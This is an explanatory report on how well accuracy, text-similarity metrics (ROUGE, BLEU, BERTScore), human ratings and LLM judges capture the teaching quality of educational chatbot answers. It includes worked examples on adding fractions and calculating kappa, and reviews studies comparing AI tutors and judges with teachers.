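# How well scores capture the quality of AI answers in teaching, and what expert interviews add

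## What makes an AI answer good for teaching?

An educational chatbot is a program that answers questions, explains ideas or gives feedback to learners and teachers in conversation. These chatbots now run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and write answers to questions and instructions. Schools, universities and companies score the answers to help them choose a chatbot, and developers score them to find out whether a new version is better than the last. The score might be the share of answers that are correct, or a mark out of five from a teacher. How meaningful such a score is depends on what counts as a good answer, which is hard to define in teaching.

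### One mistake and three replies

Take a constructed example. A pupil writes 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, having added the top numbers and then the bottom numbers. Plenty of real pupils do this. Emily Jones, in *What are the common mistakes when adding fractions?*, describes a trial by the English test developer NFER in which only 54% of Year 6 pupils (aged ten and eleven) correctly answered a question with different denominators. Adding tops and bottoms was a common error. Suppose three chatbots reply to the pupil:

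- A full solution: "Halves and thirds are pieces of different sizes, so turn both into sixths. 1/2 is 3/6 and 1/3 is 2/6. Together that makes 5/6."
- A hint: "Look at your answer again. Is two fifths bigger or smaller than one half?"
- A wrong rule: "Nice try! When the bottoms are different, multiply them to get the new bottom, then add the tops. 2 × 3 = 6 and 1 + 1 = 2, so the answer is 2/6."

An AI answer can be friendly and fluent but useless for teaching because it gives the pupil a wrong rule. For example, a wrong rule for adding fractions might lead a pupil to write 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/6. Two sixths is one third, so the pupil has added a half to a third and still has only a third.

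For a beginner, the hint is probably the best of these. Mr Barton Maths' *Probing Questions*, a page on a maths teaching site, sets out the reasoning behind it: 2/5 is 0.4, which is less than 1/2, and adding something to a half cannot make it smaller. A pupil who works this out has found the mistake alone and has a check to use on the next sum. But the hint only exposes the error, and the pupil still has to learn about sixths. It also assumes that the pupil can compare two fractions, which is why Jones suggests comparing fractions before adding them. A pupil who can't do that is stuck and would be better off with a drawing or the full solution.

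Suppose a pupil is revising the night before a test. She learned about common denominators weeks ago, but she has made a mistake and wants to find it. The full solution shows her the mistake in seconds, while a guiding question takes longer and may try her patience. *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors* (Neagu, Wong and colleagues, 2026) makes the more general point that a guiding reply that helps a student who is stuck can frustrate one who has already worked on the problem for hours and needs a direct answer.

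A teacher preparing a lesson doesn't need the sum solved or a hint for solving it, though the hint might be worth using as a question for the class. A more useful reply would warn that many pupils will add the denominators and suggest a picture that shows why this fails. None of the three chatbots gave such a reply.

Which of the two sound replies is better therefore depends on the purpose of the answer, what the person asking knows and when they ask. The wrong rule is bad for everyone. The teacher will spot it and the pupil revising might, but it is worst for the beginner, who cannot tell that it is wrong.

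### Five qualities that people call "good"

An answer is correct if its statements are true and its method works. Correctness is the easiest quality to check, and the wrong rule lacks it. The hint is an odd case because it is a question, so it contains no statement that could be true or false.

Clarity means that the learner can follow the words. All three replies are clear, which makes the wrong rule dangerous. *Large Language Models Approach Expert Pedagogical Quality in Math Tutoring* (2025) compares human and LLM tutors and reports that higher teaching quality was associated with pressing the learner for reasoning and restating what the learner had said. Readability and length had no detectable effect. This may be because nearly all the replies were readable enough, but the result is still evidence against treating polish as a sign of good teaching.

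A reply fits the learner when it suits that pupil's mistake, knowledge, aim and state of mind. Most scoring schemes apply the same criteria to every student, but *TutorCaseBench* (2026) draws its criteria from published case studies of students who, for instance, refused to work or became distressed. A reply succeeds if it applies at least one approach that worked for the kind of student in the case. Claude Opus 4.7, which has since had successors, was the strongest of the eleven models and succeeded in 55.8% of the open-ended cases, as graded by another LLM. The models were better at picking a suitable strategy from a list than at writing a suitable reply.

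Scaffolding is help, such as a hint or a guiding question, that the tutor fits to what the learner can already do and withdraws as the learner improves. Neagu and colleagues compared four existing schemes for scoring AI tutors and found agreement on the signs of scaffolding: the tutor withholds the answer, addresses the student's particular mistake, asks guiding questions, prefers small hints to full explanations and stays on topic.

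Scorers can differ in how strictly they apply those signs. The scoring instructions in *EduFair-Bench* (2026) define "answer leakage" very broadly. An answer counts as a leak if it names the key concept, performs part of one calculation, or gives a hint so specific that only one next thought is possible. Doubtful cases also count. By this criterion the full solution fails, even when it goes to the pupil who needs it the night before her test. A strict scorer could also fail the hint about two fifths. Human experts disagree about such cases too. Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026), in *Modernizing Ground Truth*, point out that one experienced educator may label a hint "effective scaffolding" while another, with an equally valid view of teaching, labels it "giving away the answer".

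Scaffolding also depends on the student going along with it. Neagu and colleagues had an LLM score 9,490 tutoring chats for how far students took up the tutor's lead, on a scale from −1 (the student steers) to +1 (the student follows). Average uptake ranged from 0.59 to 0.80 in four collections built to develop or test AI tutors. Among real students, it ranged from 0.30 to 0.68 with chatbots designed to scaffold and was about zero with ordinary chatbots. Two people who checked a sample agreed with roughly 79% of the LLM's uptake scores, so the exact figures should be treated with some caution. Neagu and colleagues don't treat low uptake as failure, since a student who pushes past a hint may know what help she needs.

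An answer's effect on learning is what the student can later do without help. Measuring it requires testing the student, ideally some time afterwards and on new problems. Researchers seldom do this. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) sorted 88 studies of LLM tutoring by the strongest claim about learners that each could support. Seventy-six had evidence of at least teaching quality, ten measured learning in human students, and one measured delayed retention or transfer to new material. Many of the 88 did not aim to show learning gains, so these figures are not a failure rate, but they do mean that most of what is known about AI tutors concerns how good the teaching looks.

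An answer that looks like good teaching does not necessarily predict learning. Lee and Park (2026), in *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions*, rated 14,637 LLM replies to 203 students on a university AI course by how much of the work each reply did for the student. The ratings added little to predictions of the students' results in three later exams when those predictions already accounted for earlier achievement and how the students conversed. This was a weak test, though, because more than 95% of the replies explained or solved the problem outright, so the ratings varied very little.

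Scoring schemes often combine several of these qualities into one score. The guide in *Uncertainty-Aware Generation and Decision-Making Under Ambiguity* (2026) uses a single score from 0 to 4 to cover correctness, scaffolding, encouraging self-correction and not overloading the student. A correct solution given outright and a well-judged hint with a small mistake might both score 2.

### Why knowing the subject is not enough to judge

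A mathematician can see at once that 2/5 is wrong, but it takes another kind of knowledge to see that the pupil has treated each fraction as a pair of separate whole numbers and to know which question will challenge that idea. The educational psychologist Lee Shulman called this pedagogical content knowledge.

Shulman (1986), in *Those Who Understand*, criticized how American states tested their teachers. California's 1875 examination gave 50 of its 1,000 points to the theory and practice of teaching and nearly all the rest to school subjects. By the 1980s, states were assessing lesson planning and classroom management and hardly tested subject knowledge. Shulman thought both approaches missed pedagogical content knowledge, which lies between subject knowledge and general teaching skill. It covers the most useful examples, analogies and explanations for a topic, and what makes the topic easy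 or hard, including the ideas that pupils of different ages bring to it. For example, Shulman proposed asking examinees how preadolescents are most likely to misunderstand photosynthesis, a question that could distinguish a biology teacher from someone who had only majored in biology.

Philip Sadler and Gerhard Sonnert tested this idea in a study they describe in *Understanding Misconceptions*, published by the American Federation of Teachers. They gave 20 multiple-choice science questions to 181 American middle-school teachers and their 9,556 students, and asked the teachers to predict the students' most common wrong answer to each question. Twelve of the questions had one very popular wrong answer. For example, 59% of students said that the wax in a burning candle all melts and drips down, and only 17% knew that it turns into invisible gases. On those twelve questions, the teachers answered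 82.5% correctly but identified the students' most common wrong answer only 42.7% of the time.

On the questions with a popular wrong answer, classes gained more over the year if the teacher both knew the science and could predict the mistake. On the other eight questions, classes gained more if the teacher knew the science, whether or not the teacher could predict mistakes. Sadler and Sonnert adjusted for students' backgrounds and starting scores, but they did not assign teachers to classes at random, so teachers with both kinds of knowledge may have had other strengths that explain the gains. Students who did poorly on a few reading and arithmetic questions in the same test did not show the benefit.

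A firm grasp of electrical circuits and the usual mistakes about them had little to do with teaching chemical reactions well. Because this knowledge was so specific to each topic, it complicates recruiting people to judge a chatbot's answers. "Domain expert" can mean someone who knows the subject, someone who knows how to teach it, or both. A good judge of replies about fractions, for example, needs to have watched children get fractions wrong.

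### Four kinds of number, and two questions to ask of them

Evaluations of educational chatbots often use four kinds of scores. Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct according to an answer key. Similarity measures how closely an answer resembles a reference answer that an expert wrote or approved. An LLM judge score is the grade that one LLM gives another system's answer based on stated criteria. A human rating is the number that a person, such as a student or teacher, gives an answer, usually on a four- or five-point scale.

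It makes sense to ask whether each is reliable and whether it is valid. Reliability is how consistently repeated scoring, or scoring by different raters, gives the same result. Validity is how well the evidence supports reading the score as a measure of the quality that its users say it measures. The standard American guidance on testing, produced jointly by three professional bodies listed in NCME's *Testing Standards*, ties validity to a particular interpretation and use of scores. An accuracy figure might therefore be valid for catching chatbots that get sums wrong but invalid for choosing a tutor for beginners. *Reliability, validity, and diagnostic evidence for multi-model LLM short-answer scoring* (2026) argues that one high figure on one set of data doesn't establish either reliability or validity.

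A score can be reliable without being valid. A word count gives the same total every time but doesn't measure whether two fifths is a sensible answer. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares such a score to a thermometer stuck at one reading. It argues that a sound judge's verdict should stay the same when an edit leaves the relevant quality alone and change when an edit alters that quality. In the study, seven LLM judges decided whether scientific claims went further than the evidence. With the judges set to a comparable level of steadiness, verdicts held through 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed for only 31.9% of the edits that mattered. The study didn't use tutoring replies, but the same test could easily be applied to them, for example by changing the 5/6 in the full solution to 2/6 and checking whether the score drops.

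In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had twelve LLM judges mark student essays several times. Averaging the repeated marks made them more consistent but no closer to human accuracy. The harshest and most lenient judges were 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale, even though all twelve agreed about equally well with human markers on which essays were better. A school that looked only at how the essays ranked would therefore miss the difference in harshness.

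Human raters can also agree with each other and still be wrong. Thomas and colleagues give the example of raters who define student engagement as raising a hand. They could agree about every child and overlook all the quiet ones who were following closely.

### Cohen's kappa

Researchers usually report the reliability of human raters, and the match between an LLM judge and a human, as a level of agreement. The plain percentage can mislead, because two raters who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time whether or not they are paying attention. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

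kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance would produce. Suppose two raters each pass or fail the same 100 chatbot answers, with these results:

| | Rater B passes | Rater B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A passes | 88 | 5 | 93 |
| Rater A fails | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 93 | 7 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 88 + 2 = 90 answers, so observed agreement is 0.90. Each rater passes 93% of answers and fails 7%. If they passed and failed answers at random at these rates, both would pass an answer with probability 0.93 × 0.93 = 0.8649 and both would fail it with probability 0.07 × 0.07 = 0.0049, so chance agreement is 0.8698. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.8698) / (1 − 0.8698) = 0.0302 / 0.1302, or about 0.23.

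The two raters had 90% raw agreement but a kappa of only 0.23. The table shows that at least one rater failed 12 of the answers, but both failed only 2 of those, which is poor agreement if the purpose is to catch bad answers. Yet kappa also depends on the mix of passes and fails. If both raters had passed 45 answers, both had failed 45 and they had split evenly on the other 10, as before, raw agreement would still be 90%, but chance agreement would fall to 0.50 and kappa would be 0.80. It is safer to publish the whole table than either figure alone.

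Thomas and colleagues report that rules of thumb for an acceptable kappa range from 0.4 to 0.8, and they prefer to use the figure as a prompt to examine the disagreements. In the worked case, that means reading ten answers. Perhaps rater A failed five full solutions for doing the pupil's thinking, and rater B failed five hints for leaving the pupil stuck. More careful marking would not make the raters agree until they had decided which pupil the answers were for.

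## What do accuracy and text-similarity scores measure?

Accuracy, the share of correct answers, is the easiest score to calculate. It works well for a sum, a date or a multiple-choice item, because a program can check the reply against an answer key and get the same result every time.

Even so, evaluators have to define what counts as the same answer. If the answer key gives 5/6, a program that looks for exactly those characters will mark "five sixths" and 10/12 wrong. Evaluators either make the chatbot reply in a fixed form or write rules for recognizing equivalent answers, and the score partly depends on how good those rules are.

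The choice and number of questions also affect what an accuracy score shows. Suppose a chatbot gets 90 of 100 questions right. The standard error, which is roughly how much the score would vary from one sample of similar questions to another, is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100) = 0.03. The chatbot's accuracy on questions of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 96%, so another chatbot that gets 93 right isn't clearly better. If the questions are multiple choice with four options, random guessing would get about 25 right. A chatbot that scores high on whole-number arithmetic may not do as well on fractions.

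A correct final answer can also come from an invalid method. Asked to simplify 16/64, a chatbot could tell a pupil to cross out the two sixes, which leaves 1/4, the right answer. The same method turns 12/24 into 1/4, but 12/24 is 1/2. An accuracy score based on final answers would still give the 16/64 explanation full credit.

### Counting shared words

Most of what learners ask for is more open than this. There are many good ways to explain how to add a half and a third, and no answer key can list them all. Similarity metrics are meant to score such answers automatically by comparing them with a reference answer. The best-known ones come from other fields. Kishore Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU in 2002 to score machine translation, and Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE in 2004 to score summaries. Shared wording is a reasonable clue to the quality of a translation, because a good translation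 should mean the same as the reference, but two good replies to a pupil may have very little in common.

The simplest version, ROUGE-1, counts single words:

precision = shared words / words in the chatbot's answer

recall = shared words / words in the reference answer

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision falls when the answer contains words that the reference lacks, and recall falls when the answer leaves out words that the reference contains. F1 combines the two and is high only if both are high.

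Suppose a teacher's reference answer for the pupil who wrote 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5 is "change both fractions to sixths then add the numerators", which has nine words. The table gives the ROUGE-1 scores of four possible replies.

| Chatbot's answer | Shared words | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| change both fractions to fifths then add the numerators | 8 | 8/9 = 0.89 | 8/9 = 0.89 | 0.89 |
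| change both fractions to sixths | 5 | 5/5 = 1.00 | 5/9 = 0.56 | 0.71 |
| turn them into sixths and sum the top numbers | 2 | 2/9 = 0.22 | 2/9 = 0.22 | 0.22 |
| is two fifths bigger or smaller than one half | 0 | 0/9 = 0 | 0/9 = 0 | 0 |

The first answer gets the highest score but is wrong, because neither a half nor a third is a whole number of fifths. The second is correct but stops halfway. The third gives the same advice as the reference in different words, and the fourth is the hint that would probably help a beginner most. A teacher might well rank the four in the opposite order. The full solution from the fractions example ("Halves and thirds are pieces of different sizes...") shares only the words "both" and "sixths" with the reference, so it scores 0.12 if each fraction counts as one word.

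ROUGE-1 also ignores word order. "Add the numerators then change both fractions to sixths" has the same nine words as the reference and scores a perfect 1.00, though a pupil who followed it would add the numerators too early. Two variants partly account for order. ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. The jumbled instruction drops to 0.75 on ROUGE-2 and 0.56 on ROUGE-L. The instruction with "fifths" gets 0.75 and 0.89, so neither variant penalises the wrong number much.

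BLEU uses precision for single words and for runs of two, three and four words:

BLEU = brevity penalty × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

Here p1 is the share of the answer's single words that also occur in the reference, p2 is the share of its two-word runs, and so on. The brevity penalty lowers the scores of answers that are too short, because even the one-word answer "sixths" has perfect word precision. The penalty equals 1 if the answer is at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − r/c) if it is shorter, where r is the length of the reference and c is the length of the answer.

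For the instruction with "fifths", the four precisions are 8/9, 6/8, 4/7 and 2/6, and BLEU is 0.60. The correct paraphrase shares no two-word sequence with the reference, so p2 is zero, which makes BLEU zero, as it is for the hint. Many programs add a small amount to avoid such zeros. Papineni and colleagues meant BLEU for whole collections of translations, where the quirks of single sentences partly average out, so using it on one short reply goes beyond its intended use.

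### Matching by meaning

BERTScore, which Tianyi Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, compares the meanings of words instead of looking for exact matches. A language model called BERT turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers that depends on the word and the sentence around it. Words used in similar ways tend to get vectors that point in similar directions. For each word in the reference, the program finds the closest word in the chatbot's answer and scores their similarity, with 1 for identical vectors. The average of these scores is the recall. Precision is the average when each word in the answer is matched to the closest word in the reference, and F1 combines the two as before.

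This would restore much of the score that the paraphrase lost. "Sum" should be close to "add", "turn" to "change", and "top numbers" at least fairly close to "numerators". But it would do little to penalize the wrong number. "Fifths" and "sixths" appear in very similar sentences, so their vectors are probably close. Even if they weren't, one word has little effect on an average. If eight words matched perfectly and "fifths" matched "sixths" at only 0.5, the average would still be 8.5/9, or 0.94.

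BERTScore would also underrate the hint. The hint's score would rise above zero, because almost any two English sentences have some similarity, but the hint doesn't mean the same as the reference and isn't supposed to. A teacher could write several references, including a hint, and score each answer by its best match. That would help, but it would mean more work for the teacher, and a wrong answer worded like any of the references would still score well.

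### How well the metrics track people's ratings

The fractions example was built to show how the metrics can go wrong, so it isn't evidence of how often they go wrong on real answers. Measuring that requires studies that compare the metrics' scores with people's ratings.

In a test of a university's information chatbot, 75 students at one institution rated its answers on a four-point scale, using 42 rubric questions that covered 14 criteria. For four criteria concerned with content, the researchers correlated the students' ratings with ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2, ROUGE-L and SacreBLEU, a standardized version of BLEU. The correlations were positive but imperfect, and they were stronger for clarity and for being up to date than for accuracy and relevance.

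That pattern fits the arithmetic above. A clear answer about course fees may resemble a well-written official answer throughout, while an inaccurate one may differ from it by a single figure. Another possible explanation is that the students' accuracy ratings were partly guesswork, because students who ask about fees often don't know the right answer. Guesswork would weaken the correlation however good the metric was. Ratings from university staff who knew the rules would help to separate the two explanations.

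Another university's website chatbot shows how hard these figures are to interpret on their own. Its search component put a relevant passage among the first five results for every test question, but its answers had an average F1 of only 0.35 and a usefulness rating of 60%. A low F1 could come from false answers, or from true ones that were longer than the reference or worded differently. A developer would have to read some of the answers to find out which.

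In an older comparison, reported in *The Challenges of Evaluating LLM Applications*, Abeysinghe and Circi (2024) built a chatbot called EdTalk to answer questions about long American education reports. It ran on GPT-3.5, which is now several generations out of date. One evaluator wrote 40 questions based on Bloom's taxonomy, a classification of tasks that runs from remembering facts to evaluating claims. An expert and a novice wrote reference answers. A second expert and a second novice rated the chatbot's answers from 1 to 5 on five criteria, without seeing the reference answers. The experts had worked with these reports for more than two years, so their expertise was in the subject matter and not necessarily in teaching it.

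The automated metric was BLEURT, which is related to BERTScore. Its developers trained it on human ratings so that its scores would resemble those people give. The table compares the AI answers' average BLEURT similarity to the expert's reference answers with their median correctness ratings.

| Type of question | BLEURT | Expert's rating | Novice's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remember | 0.45 | 2 | 5 |
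| Understand | 0.61 | 5 | 3 |
| Apply | 0.44 | 3.5 | 4 |
| Analyze | 0.47 | 4 | 4 |
| Evaluate | 0.22 | 2 | 4 |

BLEURT scores were highest on the "understand" questions, where the expert's ratings for correctness were highest and the novice's were lowest. On questions that only required remembering facts, the expert's median rating was 2 and the novice's was 5. Abeysinghe and Circi saw some similarity between BLEURT and the expert's ratings, but it disappeared when they included the novice's. Overall, they found "very little correlation" among the automated, human and LLM-based results, though they gave no correlation coefficients.

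The human ratings are also part of the problem, because the two raters barely agreed about correctness. Their Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement similar to kappa, was 0.12 for correctness, compared with 0.52 for clarity. No metric can closely match two people who contradict each other. The sample is also small, with forty questions spread over five types, and the expert column is one person's view.

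In the same study, human judges also chose between the chatbot's answers and human-written ones. They always preferred the chatbot's answers to "understand" questions, which had a BLEURT score of 0.61, and never preferred its answers to "apply" questions, which scored 0.44. A developer who saw only those two scores would be unlikely to predict such a complete reversal, which is another reason not to rely on one number.

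Similarity metrics are still useful during development. Once someone has written the reference answers, a developer can change a setting, rerun the same questions and see within minutes whether the new answers are less similar to the references. A sudden drop in the score is a good reason to look at the answers. To judge quality, developers increasingly use LLM judges, which can score an open-ended answer without a reference.

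### What a correct answer leaves open

If these problems were solved and a perfect program could find every false statement a chatbot made, an evaluator would know a good deal about the chatbot, though perhaps less than it seems.

Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, did this checking by hand. Seventy students on an introductory statistics course in Munich took a 38-question mock exam in January 2024 and received feedback from GPT-4, which is also an old model now. The model had the lecturers' correct solutions, so it didn't have to solve the problems. The author who grades the real exam read all 2,389 feedback messages and flagged anything that could mislead or confuse a first-semester student, and a second author checked the flagged errors. They found errors in 167 messages, or 7%.

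Of the faulty messages, 137 went to students who had answered wrongly and 30 to students who had answered correctly. The two kinds of answer were about equally common, so the error rate was roughly 11% after a wrong answer and under 3% after a right one. The feedback was therefore less reliable for students who had answered wrongly, and they needed it most. Each student received about 34 messages, so the overall error rate of 7% meant an average of more than two faulty messages per student.

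The errors differed in how much harm they could do. Ten students correctly interpreted a regression coefficient as 0.3021 euros, but the feedback marked them wrong and gave the answer as 30 cents, because the lecturers' solution had rounded it. Most students would recognize this mistake, though it might annoy them. In another 30 messages, the model treated a variable for whether a household had children as the number of children. Eight messages gave misleading explanations of ordinal variables, which have ranked categories. Herklotz and colleagues worry most about this last kind of error, since beginners have no reason to doubt a fluent explanation. An accuracy score that counts each error once would give the rounding mistakes and the misleading explanations equal weight.

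The other 93% of messages contained no errors, but they didn't all teach the same things. Herklotz and colleagues classified the content of 276 messages about four of the exam questions:

| What the message did | Share of messages | Share of text |
|---|---|---|
| Explained why the answer was right or wrong | 97% | 43% |
| Said whether the answer was right or wrong | 90% | 13% |
| Praised or judged the student personally | 68% | 3% |
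| Suggested strategies for the task or for learning | 60% | 16% |
| Explained the underlying concept | 44% | 21% |
| Helped students to check and manage their own learning | 21% | 4% |

The feedback often went beyond explaining a particular answer, but most of the text was closely tied to that answer. Advice that could help students catch their next mistake on their own was rare and short. This matters because the classification is based on John Hattie and Helen Timperley's theory, which holds that effective feedback moves from the task to the process of solving it and then to self-regulation. The theory also holds that personal praise is rarely effective.

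Students who gave the same correct answer could also receive different messages. On a question about measures of central tendency, such as the mean and the median, one message only confirmed that all the student's choices were such measures. Another also explained why the remaining option wasn't one, and a third explained the concepts as well. A count of errors can't distinguish between these messages. The longest may not be the best, because a student who already understands the topic may only need the confirmation.

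More recent evidence also suggests that an AI tutor can be accurate without teaching well. Cambridge University Press & Assessment's *AI mathematics tutors weaker than human counterparts*, published on December 1, 2026, reports a study in which teaching mathematics with AI was fast and largely accurate but less effective than one-to-one human tuition. According to Tes' *AI tutors 'less effective' than humans for teaching maths* (2026), one AI tool struggled to give students high-quality feedback, and the researchers called the evidence base for AI tutors "lacking" as the government plans to provide them for disadvantaged students. Mathematical mistakes could account for part of the gap in effectiveness, but a tool could give poor feedback even if its mathematics were perfect.

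A separate Cambridge trial may explain such a gap. *Human tutoring, generative AI tutoring and independent internet search* (Downes, 2026) describes the trial, in which Megan Ennion and Ros McLellan randomly assigned students aged 16 to 18 at an English sixth-form college to a human tutor, an AI tutor from the education nonprofit Khan Academy, or internet search without AI features. All the students worked on difficult mathematics questions in two 20-minute rounds. Both the human and AI tutors gave hints and withheld the answers.

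In *研究：AI辅导学生掌握难题方面表现不及教师*, 张 (2026) reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua that the students with human tutors solved the most problems. Afterwards 5.8% of them said they felt stressed, compared with 19.2% of those with the AI tutor and 32% of those who searched the internet. The AI group reported putting more effort into the second round than the human-tutored group did. Ennion interprets the results to mean that teachers are better at noticing confusion and frustration and adjusting their help. An answer key can't test whether a tutor notices that a student is lost. The trial took place at a single college, and the students had help available while they solved the problems.

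### Where accuracy is the right measure

For some uses, correctness is nearly all that matters. A student who asks when an exam starts needs the right time and place, not a guiding question. Accuracy is a much better measure than similarity here. If the reference is "the exam starts at 9 on Monday in the main hall", an answer that replaces "Monday" with "Tuesday" shares 10 of 11 words and has a ROUGE-1 score of 0.91, even though a student who relied on it would miss the exam. The answer key has to be current, since checking against last year's timetable would mark correct answers as wrong.

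Accuracy also suits cases where a teacher wants an answer key for closed questions, such as those on a worksheet. The teacher can explain the answers, and an error in the key could mislead a whole class.

For explanations, accuracy works better as a minimum requirement than as one part of an average score. Suppose a rubric gives up to five points each for correctness, clarity and friendliness. The wrong rule in the fractions example might get 1, 5 and 5, a fairly high average of 3.7. An evaluator who checks correctness first would reject the reply regardless of its tone.

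Checking a hint for accuracy is slightly different, because a question can mislead without stating anything false. The checker has to work out what a pupil would do after reading the hint. "Is two fifths bigger or smaller than one half?" helps the pupil notice the mistake, but "Have you tried multiplying the bottoms and adding the tops?" leads to the wrong answer 2/6.

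## Can an LLM judge score answers as a teacher would?

An LLM judge can consider a pupil's mistake, a hint and a teacher's criteria together, so it can at least try to predict what the pupil would do after reading the hint, which no answer key can show. It can also score thousands of answers in the time a teacher needs for a few. In the studies so far, LLM judges' scores were fairly close to people's on whether an answer was correct or encouraging, but much less reliable on whether it drew out the pupil's thinking.

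### Building a judge

Suppose a school wants to score chatbot replies to pupils who have added fractions wrongly. It could build a judge in six steps:

1. Choose the criteria. Teachers decide which qualities matter, such as "does not give away the solution", and describe what earns each score.
2. Write the prompt. It contains the criteria, the pupil's work and the chatbot's reply. It also needs rules for doubtful cases, such as whether a hint that mentions sixths gives too much away.
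3. Decide whether to add a reference answer. This can help the judge to spot mistakes, but it may also make the judge mark down a good reply that takes another route.
4. Ask for reasons as well as a score. The judge might have to list what the reply covers and what it leaves out before giving a number. The list helps a developer to trace odd scores, although an LLM's stated reasons may not be what produced the number.
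5. Compare the judge with experts, who score a sample of replies without seeing the judge's scores.
6. Revise the prompt where the scores differ, then test the final version on new replies. Otherwise the prompt may fit the quirks of one sample and work less well on others.

### A judge for programming questions

Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses*, carried out most of this procedure. Their questions came from Dodona, an online platform for learning to code, where students on an introductory Python course posted 1,140 questions in one semester. The researchers drew a random sample of 200 and discarded 30 that contained personal information or were unsuitable, for example because they lacked context. One expert then wrote a reference answer to each of the remaining 170, naming the problem and giving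 hints without revealing a complete solution.

The judge compared each answer with an expert's, without being given the student's question. It listed the expert's teaching points, noted which were missing and what was superfluous, explained its verdict in a few sentences and gave a score from 0 to 5. Both omissions and padding could lower the score. An answer scored 5 if it covered everything in the expert's answer or offered an equivalent solution. A score of 3 or more meant the answer was fit to show a student.

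To tune the judge, the researchers used 100 AI-written answers that an expert had scored with the same rubric. They chose the answers to represent two common faults. Fifty came from a run with no word limit and tended to be wordy, and 50 came from a run with a target of 100 words and could leave out something important. The researchers kept adjusting the prompt until it brought no further gains. Averaged over three runs, the judge gave exactly the expert's score in 55% of cases and came within one point in 91.66%. The weighted kappa was 0.655. This version of Cohen's kappa gives partial credit for near misses:

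weighted kappa = 1 − (average gap between judge and expert / average gap expected by chance)

The average gap was therefore about a third of what chance would produce, which is respectable for open-ended answers. But "within one point" is a lenient standard on this scale, because one point separates an unfit answer (2) from a fit one (3). About 37% of scores were off by exactly one point, and another 8% by more.

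The agreement figures are probably also too high, because the researchers measured agreement on the same 100 answers they had used to tune the prompt and report no test on fresh answers. Almousa, Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues (2026) checked an LLM more thoroughly on a related task in *Evaluating Feedback Focus and Pedagogical Adaptivity in LLM-Generated Feedback on Student Writing*. The LLM sorted comments on students' writing by subject, such as mistakes or missing detail. After four rounds of work on the definitions, they measured the LLM's agreement with people on 100 comments (kappa 0.78). They then used another 400 to check that the LLM's labels led to the same conclusions as people's labels. Sorting comments is easier than judging their quality, but an LLM judge for programming could be checked in the same way.

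### Did the models answer better than the teachers?

Van Mullem and colleagues used their judge to compare AI answers with the answers educators gave during the course. The educators averaged 2.925 out of 5. Gemini 3 Flash, an inexpensive Google model that now has successors, averaged 3.335. About 82% of its answers reached the threshold of 3, compared with 65% of the educators' answers. Answering all 1,140 questions with it would have cost $5.67. The researchers conclude that LLMs outperformed the educators.

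The scores support only the narrower claim that the models' answers covered more of what one expert would have taught. That expert could miss things. In one example, a student's program for the distance between two points on Earth converted angles to radians but never stored the results. The reference answer and an AI answer both explained this, but the AI answer added that the program should round the distance to the nearest whole number instead of cutting off the decimals. The judge and the expert who scored the answer each took off a point for the extra advice.

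But the advice was right, because the assignment asks for rounding. With only the reference answer's correction, the program would calculate 8,947.93 km for the sample input and print 8947 instead of 8948, so the student would still have failed the test. The judge and the expert agreed perfectly about this AI answer, and both undervalued it. An educator who noticed something that the reference answer had missed could lose a point in the same way.

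The educators were also short of time. In the radians example, the student asked for help at 23:38 and an educator replied at 23:41. A teacher who expects a follow-up message may sensibly deal with one problem and wait. The judge scores each message as if it were the whole lesson, so it would count the points the teacher was saving for later as missing.

The models also had another advantage, because their instructions for answering students had in effect been fitted to the test. The researchers tried many versions of these instructions on the same 170 questions, with the same judge, and kept what scored well. The educators had written their answers before the test existed. The two averages also don't cover the same set of questions, because educators had answered only 134 of the 170. Students had solved the others themselves or no longer needed help.

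Nobody checked the judge on educators' answers either, since all 100 answers used for tuning came from LLMs. Random errors would largely cancel out over 134 answers, but a consistent bias would not. If the judge scored short, informal messages from people about 0.4 points too low, correcting for this would erase the models' lead. In a fairer comparison, several teachers would rate educators' and LLMs' answers to the same questions without knowing who wrote them. Van Mullem and colleagues are more cautious in practice than in their conclusion, since on Dodona the LLM only drafts an answer, which an educator checks and edits before the student sees it.

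### Which qualities judges score well and badly

LLM judges do best when there is a fact to check. Soliman, Kotte and colleagues, in *Retrieval-Augmented Chatbots for Scalable Educational Support in Higher Education*, had GPT-4 and five course instructors mark 60 answers from a university chatbot as correct or incorrect. By majority vote, the instructors marked 48 answers correct, and GPT-4 marked 49 correct. They also report substantial agreement between GPT-4 and the instructors on individual answers.

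A larger study, *Narrowing the Gap* (Lee Solano, Koutcheme and colleagues, 2025), covered a wider range of qualities. It tested how well eight AI systems explained errors in C programs to beginners. Four experienced teaching staff checked 800 explanations against eight yes-or-no criteria, and three LLM judges checked 64,000. An explanation met a criterion only if all three judges passed it. The table shows agreement on seven of the criteria, measured with Gwet's AC1. Like kappa, AC1 allows for chance agreement, but it is less distorted when nearly every answer gets the same verdict.

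| Criterion | Agreement among experts | Agreement between experts and LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| Is technically correct | 0.84 | 0.75 |
| Doesn't give the full solution | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| Leaves the student room to think | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Suits a beginner | 0.62 | 0.71 |
| Contains nothing wrong or irrelevant | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Contains everything critical to understanding the error | 0.56 | 0.05 |
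| Offers a relevant guiding question or statement | −0.12 | 0.08 |

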